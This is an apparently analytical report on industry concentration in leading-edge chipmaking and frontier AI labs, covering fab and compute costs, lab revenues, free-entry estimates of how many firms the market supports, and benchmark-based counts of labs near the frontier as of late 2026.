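*Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rapidus also plans to charge less than TSMC, at about $20,000 for a 2nm wafer. At that price, Rapidus would have to sell 750,000 wafers for its revenue to match its public funding so far, even before running costs. GlobalFoundries' one leading-edge fab would have needed more than a year at full capacity to process that many. A low price may attract the first customers, but it leaves less money for the node after 2nm.

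### Terafab and its captive customers

Terafab is a planned chip complex in Texas, backed by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) reports that the complex is meant to secure computing power for those two companies and for the AI lab xAI. Unlike Rapidus, Terafab therefore starts with customers who are almost certain to buy. Economists call such buyers captive because they belong to the same group as the seller.

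The initial investment in Terafab is $16.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. That is slightly less than the roughly $18 billion that one leading-edge fab would cost in 2026 if fab costs had kept rising 11 percent a year, and Terafab is also supposed to make memory and to package and test its chips on the same site. The larger totals that have been reported, from $55 billion up to $119 billion for a later expansion, reflect ambitions more than money spent.

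Terafab will license Intel's 14A manufacturing process, so it does not have to invent its own, and Musk's team will build and run the plant, according to *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), from the Hungarian news site HardverFokusz.hu. Terafab has also begun to order equipment from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, and from other suppliers, according to the same report. Its foundry manager spent 18 years at Intel and ran fabs in Arizona, according to Zafar's *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (2026).

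Terafab has not yet produced any chips. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips. Before Terafab can manufacture in volume, it needs a finished building, a trained workforce and a 14A process that works outside Intel's own fabs. GlobalFoundries successfully used a 14nm process licensed from Samsung, but it already had working fabs and experienced engineers.

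TSMC may also become involved in Terafab, whose managers have discussed having TSMC help build and maintain the plant and rent capacity there, without licensing its technology. In October Musk rejected rumours that TSMC would take over the project but raised the idea of subletting cleanroom space (Shilov, 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*). If TSMC did rent space, Terafab would add to the capacity of the largest foundry, although it was meant to reduce dependence on existing ones.

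### What would count as a reversal

Faster growth in demand should make room for more firms, and companies are trying to enter. AI demand only partly explains these attempts. Intel's foundry effort and Rapidus both began before the surge in AI orders, and Rapidus was meant to give Japan a secure domestic supply of advanced chips. Terafab is the clearest response to the shortage of AI chips.

All three also have help that an ordinary private entrant would lack. Japan pays most of Rapidus's fixed cost (F), Musk's companies guarantee Terafab part of its sales (S), and Intel can spread its costs over its own processors. Rapidus and Terafab also avoid much of the cost of developing a process by licensing technology from IBM and Intel. GlobalFoundries had similar help but still left the leading edge, after its owner had spent more than Japan has put into Rapidus so far.

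Conditions are better for entrants now than in 2018, because TSMC cannot meet demand for its chips and large buyers have a reason to pay for a second supplier. But rivals that get orders only because TSMC is full could lose them if TSMC builds enough fabs or AI spending falls.

Intel could provide the clearest evidence of a reversal by the end of 2028. Having fallen behind, it would again be a serious competitor at the leading edge if its sales to outside customers passed Samsung's current $3.3 billion a quarter and named customers had committed to 14A as well as 18A-P. A few small orders would not show this. If Intel stopped developing new nodes, the number of leading-edge firms would fall to two.

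Rapidus would show that the market can support another manufacturer if customers who could have used TSMC ordered its 2nm chips in volume and came back for a second design. If it kept producing only because the state covered its losses, it would add a manufacturer without showing this. The delay makes 2028 early to judge, since only Rapidus's standard chips are due well before then.

Terafab would need good yields on 14A and, eventually, buyers outside Musk's group. If it supplied only its owners, it would be a return to the older model of companies making their own chips, which AMD and IBM both found too expensive. TSMC's share is the broadest measure of concentration. A fall from 72.5 percent while TSMC had spare capacity would be strong evidence that concentration was weakening, because customers would be choosing its rivals even though TSMC could supply them.

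## What does it cost to stay at the AI frontier, and is revenue keeping up?

As leading-edge chipmaking consolidated, its fixed costs rose 13 percent a year and its market grew 5 percent a year. Both costs and revenue are growing much faster in AI. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that spending on computing power is tripling every year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Revenue is growing about as fast. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. At these rates, even a modest gap between cost and revenue growth can change, within a year or two, how many labs the market supports, so it matters which costs are counted.

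### Four costs that are easy to confuse

The quoted price of an AI model is usually the cost of the final training run, which produces the model that customers use. Korinek and Vipra report that Epoch AI estimated the computing cost of that run at $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. They also report that over 15 years, the computing used in leading models grew 4.1-fold a year, while spending on it grew about threefold a year because chips became cheaper. The cost of a final run is entirely sunk, so a lab can earn it back only by selling access to the model before a better one replaces it.

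Labs spend much more on computing before the final training run than on the run itself. They test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that fail or that they never release. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6 percent, went to final runs. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts before listing their shares in January 2026. To estimate their spending on final runs, Denain and Wu converted the calculations used to train each released model into hours of chip use and priced each hour at roughly $1.50 to $3.00. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million of research compute and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. The error margins are wide. One video model makes up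 about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run total, and without it MiniMax's share would be close to Z.ai's.

Research compute is a better measure of the fixed cost of staying at the frontier than the final training run, because a company with only enough money for the final run would have to know in advance which design works at that scale. Research compute is also a sunk cost, although what a lab learns from one model helps it build the next.

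Staff cost less than computing. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, 3.5 times the $489 million it spent a year earlier. Computing cost nearly six times as much as staff that quarter, and $1.1 billion of the staff bill was stock, which uses no cash. A lab can stop paying salaries, although it can't recover what it has already paid. The cost of data is harder to estimate, partly because labs increasingly generate their own. Korinek and Vipra point out that this replaces data with computing, so some of what labs spend on data appears in the research compute bill.

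The data centre is the largest of the four costs and the most recoverable. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of an AI data centre that draws one gigawatt of power at $38 billion up front, plus $0.9 billion a year in running costs. Its owner can use it to train a model and then to serve customers, and can rent out spare capacity. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

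A lab that rents computing avoids the up-front payment, but not always the risk. Anthropic's contracts run for between one and 20 years, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company largely cannot cancel $518 billion of them. Either side can end the SpaceX deal of May 2026 with 90 days' notice, however. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought about half of its computing, worth $5.0 billion, under short-term commitments, and it told investors that this cost significantly more than the same capacity on a multi-year contract.

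A lab with a long contract might sublet capacity it no longer needs and lose only the difference between the contract price and the market price. But labs are most likely to have spare capacity when demand for AI is weak, and the market price would probably be low then. So a long lease is more of a sunk cost than it looks during a shortage.

### Has revenue outgrown spending?

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra saw rising investment requirements as "a growing force towards natural monopoly", and thought these requirements had contributed to the takeovers of the smaller companies Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. But they left open whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

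Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives figures from the amended filing that partly answer the question. The table compares spending on all computing, for research and for serving customers, with revenue. The 2026 figures are estimates.

| Lab and year | Computing ($ billion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of computing |
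|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 28.7 | 50.2 | 1.75 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 17 | 13.1 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| Both, 2025 | 23.8 | 17.7 | 0.74 |
| Both, 2026 | 78.7 | 85.2 | 1.08 |

Anthropic's computing figure for 2025, $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, comes from Epoch AI, which used press reports from before the filing. It is consistent with the $4.4 billion in the filing for the first nine months. The 2026 row includes a fourth quarter set equal to the third. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 is from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before. OpenAI's 2026 revenue is the least certain number. It is interpolated from the company's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated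 to a full year), which was about $21 billion at the end of 2025 and just over $40 billion in August.

On these figures, the two labs' revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year and their spending on computing grew 3.3-fold. Revenue outpaced spending only because of Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion on hand, so its customers have paid for most of its growth. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Its reported net loss was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion was an accounting charge, mostly on notes that convert into shares.

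OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, well over twice its revenue (Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its operating loss for one quarter was $13.5 billion (Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, citing the Financial Times). The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information (2026), *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*).

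Even at Anthropic, costs have recently grown faster than revenue. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose 47 percent and its computing bill rose 77 percent, so revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic blames expensive short-term capacity, which it plans to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. Sacra estimates that the company's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. At that pace, revenue would grow 2.3-fold in a year, more slowly than spending has grown recently. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

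### What the free-entry formula gives

The free-entry formula, N = √(S/F), estimates the number of firms a market can hold, N, from buyers' spending, S, and the fixed cost, F. The two labs' revenue is a guide to S, and their computing is a guide to F. On that basis, S/F rose about 45 percent from 2025 to 2026, which raised the number of labs the market could hold by about 20 percent, or from five to six, for example. At the growth rates in chipmaking, the same formula gives a decline of nearly 4 percent a year in the number of firms.

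The result is sensitive to both growth rates, though. If S grew 2.3-fold a year, as Anthropic's run rate did in the autumn, and F kept growing 3.3-fold, the number of labs would fall by about 16 percent in a year, from five to about four. The computing figures also include the cost of serving customers, which is not fixed. If research took a smaller share of the total in 2026 than in 2025, F grew more slowly than the table suggests, and the market has room for more labs than calculated.

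The formula can also give a rough estimate of how many labs the market can support. Research took 60 percent of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. Applying that share to each company's 2026 computing budget gives a fixed cost of about $30 billion for OpenAI and $17 billion for Anthropic. An estimate cited by You and Bye has the generative AI market approaching $200 billion a year. For a market of that size, the formula gives two labs at OpenAI's level of spending and three at Anthropic's. Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, and the labs of Google, Meta and SpaceX.

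As in chipmaking around 2002, there seem to be more firms than current sales can support. Much of this gap comes from timing, because labs do research now to earn revenue later. If S is $600 billion, three times the present market, the formula gives four labs at OpenAI's cost and five at Anthropic's. Korinek and Vipra were therefore right to compare costs with expected profits instead of current ones. The present number of frontier labs makes economic sense if the market triples soon, but looks too high if it stops growing.

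### Labs choose how much to spend

Labs set F partly in response to the market, although the formula treats it as given. In December 2025, Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. Then demand for its coding products surged. By September 2026 it had signed contracts worth up to $517 billion over about a decade, according to the Chinese news report *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙). By November its purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion. OpenAI likewise raised its planned computing spending from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

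Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs predicts this escalation in a growing market. The increase in S/F during 2026 may therefore reflect only a delay between a jump in revenue and the spending that follows. Anthropic's computing cost about $39 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter, and the company has $69.8 billion of committed payments due in the 12 months after September 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

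Investors' hopes also affect F. In its stock market listing, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). At those prices the sale would raise $56–63 billion, more than the company's likely revenue for all of 2026. Money raised this way lets a lab spend ahead of its sales. A rival that wants to keep up then needs similar backing, whatever its revenue.

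The formula also divides sales equally among the firms, but most of the revenue growth has gone to the two leaders. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and spent $183 million on research compute. Over nine months of 2025, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and spent $142 million. Both companies spend far less than a frontier lab, but their fixed costs are much larger relative to their sales.

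The simple formula also leaves out price competition, which has had a small effect on Anthropic so far. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

### A $19 billion training run in 2028?

In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, tmychow forecasts that a leading model in 2028 will need a training run costing $19 billion and a data centre costing $152–304 billion. The forecast starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and whose final training run tmychow estimates cost $63 million. Over the two years from GPT-4 to its successor GPT-4.5, "effective compute" grew about 100-fold, with a factor of ten from more computing and another factor of ten from better algorithms. For progress to continue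 at the same rate, with algorithms improving as before, computing has to grow roughly another 30-fold by 2028. The 2028 run would then use about 300 times as much computing as GPT-4's, and 300 times $63 million is about $19 billion.

The next step converts the cost of the run into the cost of a data centre. GPT-4's run occupied 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months. A data centre that lasts four years could do 16 such runs, so tmychow multiplies $19 billion by 16 to get $304 billion. This method values GPT-4's own data centre at $1 billion, or four times the price of its chips. A data centre that xAI built in Atlanta cost only about twice as much as its chips, so tmychow halves the result to get the lower figure of $152 billion.

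Current construction costs are consistent with the conversion. At Epoch AI's prices, building one gigawatt and running it for four years costs $41.6 billion, so three months of use costs $2.6 billion. A $19 billion run would occupy about 7.3 gigawatts for three months, and building that much would cost $278 billion. The result depends heavily on the length of the run, because the same run spread over six months would need half the capacity.

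tmychow's treatment of chip prices is harder to defend. tmychow expects cheaper hardware to make no material difference and leaves it out. But if computing grows 4.1-fold a year and spending on it grows 3.09-fold, as Korinek and Vipra report, the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 25 percent a year, which would bring it to about a quarter of its 2023 level by 2028. The run would then cost less than $5 billion, and the data centre $37–74 billion.

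Labs may spend $19 billion anyway. If OpenAI puts 60 percent of its computing budget into research in 2026, and a tenth of that research spending into final training runs, as in 2024, it is spending about $3 billion on final runs, six times what it spent in 2024. Another sixfold increase would bring the total to $18 billion in 2028, although that would cover all the models released that year, not just one. The 60 percent share comes from Anthropic and the one-tenth share from 2024, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But it suggests that labs respond to cheaper chips by training larger models, so cheaper chips do not necessarily lower the cost of competing.

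A data centre of this size no longer looks extraordinary. At $38 billion per gigawatt, tmychow's range works out to four to eight gigawatts. According to 龙, Anthropic has contracted for at least 14.8 gigawatts and OpenAI plans to have 30 by 2030, spread over many sites. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release and is trending towards $770 billion.

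tmychow doubted that the technology companies backing the labs could afford such a build-out. Even the lower figure would have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow, the money left over after investment. Since then, the labs' own revenue has become large enough to support much of the borrowing. Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

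The forecast still implies that few labs could compete. If a $19 billion run is a tenth of a lab's research compute, the fixed cost of competing in 2028 is $190 billion a year. For the free-entry formula to allow three labs, buyers would have to spend about $1.7 trillion a year, which would require the market to almost triple each year for two years. If it only doubled each year, it would reach $800 billion and support two labs.

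### If scaling slows

Growth at these rates has to end eventually because, as Korinek and Vipra note, no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever. They add that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. You and Bye calculate, "very naively" in their words, that frontier AI revenue would match the current world economy in about six years if it kept tripling. Either growth slows before then or AI changes the economy drastically.

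Chip supply could impose a limit sooner. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 10–15 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the top five labs together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. The labs' computing power can grow faster than the total supply for a while if they take capacity from other users. Once they have most of that capacity, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers add chips.

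Revenue growth could also slow without any shortage. You and Bye raise the possibility that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software by themselves, caused a one-off jump in 2026. They compare it with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. But each new ability could open another market, and revenue growth has already lasted longer than the history of large companies would suggest.

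tmychow expects the number of surviving labs to depend on how scaling slows. If larger models continue to bring large gains, only a few labs survive. If the gains become smaller and depend more on new research ideas, each lab may do best at something different, and several survive. This fits Sutton's model, which allows more firms when extra spending soon brings little improvement.

If progress stopped altogether, labs could cut research while customers went on adopting existing models. Bye and You think that if the two leaders' revenue passed $300 billion a year in 2027 and capabilities then froze, AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry. Lower fixed costs and a growing market would allow more producers to compete. But tmychow expects free open-weight models to match the labs' products in this case, and the resulting price competition would somewhat reduce the number of producers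 the market could support. Most of the profit would then go to companies that own popular applications.

Labs with long contracts could be in trouble before they reach these long-run outcomes. Anthropic warned investors that its revenue depends mainly on usage and that much of it is not under long-term contract (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, while Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion. If revenue stayed at October's run rate of $80 billion, it would exceed the next year's committed payments by only about 15 percent, before salaries and any further short-term computing. A slowdown in revenue could therefore force labs out while their spending was still rising under contracts signed in better years, even if cheaper research would later have let them stay.

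## How many companies are at the AI frontier now?

The free-entry formula suggested that current sales can support only two or three frontier labs. Observers disagree about how many there already are. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a race between three labs: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay written three months earlier, counts ten large labs worldwide and five credible American ones, adding Meta and SpaceX's xAI to those three. All three counts can be right because they differ in how far behind the leader a lab can be and still be included.

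### Counting by months behind the leader

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year before that.

We count a company as within six months of the leader if its best released model scores at least as high as the world's best model did six months earlier. On 1 September 2026, for example, a company needed 156.22, the highest score any model had reached by 1 March. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max qualified with 156.42, and xAI's Grok 4.6 fell just short with 156.15. The table applies this rule to Epoch AI's scores on the first day of each month shown.

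| Date | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1 | 1 | no data |
| April 2024 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| October 2024 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| April 2025 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| October 2025 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| April 2026 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| September 2026 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| December 2026 | at least 2 | at least 2 | at least 8 |

The last row gives minimums, because the full list of scores ends in August. The row also includes two later scores, Lee's 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*) and the website Globaia's 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The true numbers are probably higher, because Google, Meta and Moonshot have released new models since August.

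The number of companies within twelve months of the leader has risen from two in April 2024 to ten in September 2026. The number within six months rose to six by October 2024 and has stayed between four and six since then. The number within three months has never exceeded three and shows no trend. The count is therefore not falling on any of the three measures, whereas the number of leading-edge chipmakers fell at nearly every node from 130nm to 10nm. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, likewise saw stronger competition in 2025 and no consolidation.

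Small differences in score can change the counts for shorter periods. In April 2026 the three-month count included only the leader, OpenAI. But Anthropic missed the required score by a tenth of a point and Google by less than half a point, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI was alone at the frontier. The twelve-month count is steadier because the gaps between companies are larger that far behind the leader.

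One company was alone at the frontier in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 had a significant technological lead. A year later, they reported that 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. GPT-4 was 18 months old by then, so the figure counts companies within 18 months of the leader.

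Epoch's scores show only six such companies in October 2024, partly because they cover fewer models. LMSYS listed more than a hundred, while Epoch rates a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. xAI's Grok-2, for example, was third on the LMSYS leaderboard that September, but Epoch's first score for it dates from December. The two rankings also measure different things. On LMSYS, the leading OpenAI model had only a 57 percent chance of beating Meta's, which ranked fifth, so users would often have struggled to tell the top five apart.

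### Three companies have held the record

The top-scoring model now changes often. GPT-4 led for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of seven weeks. Some of those changes were between models from the same company. Globaia counts 12 changes between companies.

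Many companies are about a year behind the leader, but every record since March 2023 has belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The next table shows how the ten companies stood on 1 September 2026. "Months behind" is the number of months since another model first beat the company's best score.

| Company | Best model scored | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0 |
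| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.18 | 6.9 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 9.5 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.17 | 10.8 |

Six companies were between 5.9 and 6.9 months behind, so moving the cutoff from six months to seven would raise the count from five to eight. Epoch's margin of error is larger than that one-month difference. Its 90 percent range for Grok 4.6 is almost four points wide, which is about three months of progress at the recent rate. It is safer to describe the field as two companies in front, six about half a year behind, and two more nine to eleven months behind.

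Google's position in this table is probably too low. Every closed Google model Epoch scored between March and August came from the smaller, cheaper Flash lines, and the company had not yet released its next large model.

### The field in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI still led in October and November. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index in late October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked second with 57, and the two companies held the top five places. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, came next with 50. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place.

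Which of the top two models ranks first depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but finds it weak at software engineering.

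The evidence that Google is a third frontier lab is more mixed. Benaich notes that in early October it led the Arena ranking, which, like LMSYS, measures which answers people prefer. On the Artificial Analysis index, Meta ranked third in September, ahead of Google. Google passed Meta with Gemini 4 in October but was still eight points behind Anthropic. Kan and colleagues call Google's November model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement but still overrated.

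Meta and xAI have large budgets and compete near the frontier, but neither leads. Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder, scores 44 on the new index. Its newest, Muse Ember, came out in November and scores only 36. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts its cost at $0.14 per task, compared with $6.95 for Muse Wonder. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also scores 36 but costs almost three times as much as Muse Ember. Meta is therefore also competing on price, in a part of the market where its distance from the frontier matters less.

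On 10 November Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He expected Grok 5, the next version, to surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The admission is more informative than the forecast, because Musk had a commercial reason to say the opposite. Even if the forecast is right, Anthropic will probably have released a better model by then.

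Chinese developers make up most of the rest of the group. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a gap of four to 14 months. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI estimated in spring 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

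Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much these estimates depend on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis placed it within three points of Fable 5. On Epoch's index, it scored five points below Fable 5, at a level OpenAI had passed in early March, more than four months earlier.

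The gap looked larger on the new Artificial Analysis index, which gives 60 percent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. The leading model from an open-weight developer, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the top model. The previous gap was three points. Developers can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, but this is harder when the questions are secret. Epoch warns that open-weight developers may train towards public tests more than others do, in which case Epoch's own index would overstate their models' abilities.

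*How far behind are open models?* measures this effect. It found that open models were roughly 4–6 months behind the closed frontier on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on eight private ones. If the four Chinese companies in the table above were four months further back than their scores imply, the number of companies within six months of the frontier in September 2026 would fall from five to three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), and the number within twelve months would fall only from ten to nine. This is a rough adjustment, since Google's and Meta's scores may also be inflated and not every Chinese model is open. But it shows that the case for a crowded frontier is strong only if companies most of a year behind still count as being at the frontier.

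### Leaving the frontier without closing

The group of companies within a year of the leader has changed. Between April 2025 and September 2026, Mistral and Microsoft dropped out, while Moonshot, Z.ai and Thinking Machines joined. A company can drop out without closing. The French lab Mistral was within six months of the leader in October 2024 and about 20 months behind in September 2026, but it still releases and sells models. It resembles the chipmakers that stopped moving to new nodes but kept running their older fabs.

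Microsoft and Amazon have the money to compete but are competing less urgently. Both chief executives have said they are content for others to lead (Siegler 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). The companies own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can offer customers the best models without training them. Both still have teams working on their own frontier models.

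Other departures are easy to miss because nobody announced them. Epoch's list includes models from China's 01.AI and Baichuan and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, but none released after May 2024. All three developers were already well behind GPT-4 when their last listed models came out.

The best-known exits of 2024 did not change the counts. In March, Microsoft hired the co-founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy", because the buyer gets the people without formally buying the company. None of the three start-ups has a model on Epoch's list, though they might have reached the frontier without these deals.

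xAI's move into SpaceX in February 2026 was a change of owner. The lab kept releasing models, and it remains independent of the other frontier labs, so the number of competitors stayed the same. Had Google or Meta bought it, the number would have fallen by one.

A company that falls behind can also come back. In early April 2026, Meta's best model on Epoch's list was still the year-old Llama 4 Maverick, which left Meta nearly 19 months behind the leader. On 8 April it released Muse Spark, which cut the gap to less than five months. *The Warring States Period* attributes the recovery to heavy spending, including very large pay packages for researchers hired from rivals. SMIC was the only chipmaker to return after missing a node. Meta's recovery shows that a lab a year and a half behind can return, though not that returning is easy.

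### New labs

Several companies now in the group are young. xAI, founded in March 2023, had the third-ranked model on the LMSYS leaderboard 17 months later. Moonshot first appeared on Epoch's list in July 2025, about seven months behind the leader. A year later, its Kimi K3 was less than five months behind.

Labs founded since 2024 have made less progress. The most successful on Epoch's list is Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, which released its first two scored models in July 2026. The better of them, Inkling-Small, was about nine months behind the leader at the time. In November the company released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that Artificial Analysis scored at 20 on its new index, where the leaders were close to 60. Inkling 2 Mini was designed to do well for its small size, so its score is weak evidence of how good a model Thinking Machines could build. Safe Superintelligence,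 founded in 2024, has no model on Epoch's list.

The twelve-month count has risen because of these entries. Since the end of 2023, new companies have repeatedly come within a year of the leader, and a few have come within six months, but none has taken the lead.

### Models the public cannot see

All these counts use released models, but labs usually finish a model some time before releasing it. Siegler reported in August 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, and that OpenAI had paused development of some while it worked on possible safety problems. At 14 points a year, a lab that holds a model back for three months is three or four points further ahead than its released models show. Followers may also have unreleased models, but they have more reason to release their best work quickly because they are trying to win customers from the leaders.

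The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's models in autumn 2026, including some that had not been released. According to Globaia, METR measured faster recent progress than Anthropic did, mainly because it included these newer models. The gap between Anthropic and its followers was therefore probably wider than public scores implied, though nobody outside the labs can say by how much.

Some of that hidden lead may since have become visible. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, near the top of the range implied by Epoch's trend for that date. This was eight points above the September record, or about seven months of progress at the earlier rate. The counts reflect such a jump only after a delay, because they compare each company with the leader's past scores. To be within six months of the leader on 1 June 2027, a company will need to have reached 174. Google would have to gain 17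 points in the nine months after its August score, a much faster pace than the frontier has sustained since 2024. If most followers fall short, the six-month count will drop next summer even if no company has stopped competing.

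## Can a latecomer catch up more easily in AI than in chips?

Meta recovered from far behind the AI frontier, but among leading-edge chipmakers only SMIC has returned after missing a node. A late chipmaker has to build a fab before it can learn to run a leading-edge process, because engineers tune the process's thousand or more steps by running wafers through the machines that will make the product. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the newest nodes need. Rapidus still has no chip in volume production four years after its founding, whereas xAI had one of the world's top-ranked models within a year and a half of its founding.

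An AI lab can get much of what it needs from other companies by renting computers, hiring researchers, reading papers, downloading open-weight models and training on a rival's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether these methods can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. They can only if they help the smaller lab much more than the leader, because a method that both can use leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

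### Renting computers and hiring researchers

An AI lab can rent chips and pay only for the hours it uses, but nobody rents out leading-edge fabs this way. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed investors in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of a speculative figure for OpenAI's comparable model, o1. On chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 35 percent of that speed in practice, the training would take about 3.2 million chip-hours. Renting them at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour would cost about $5–10 million.

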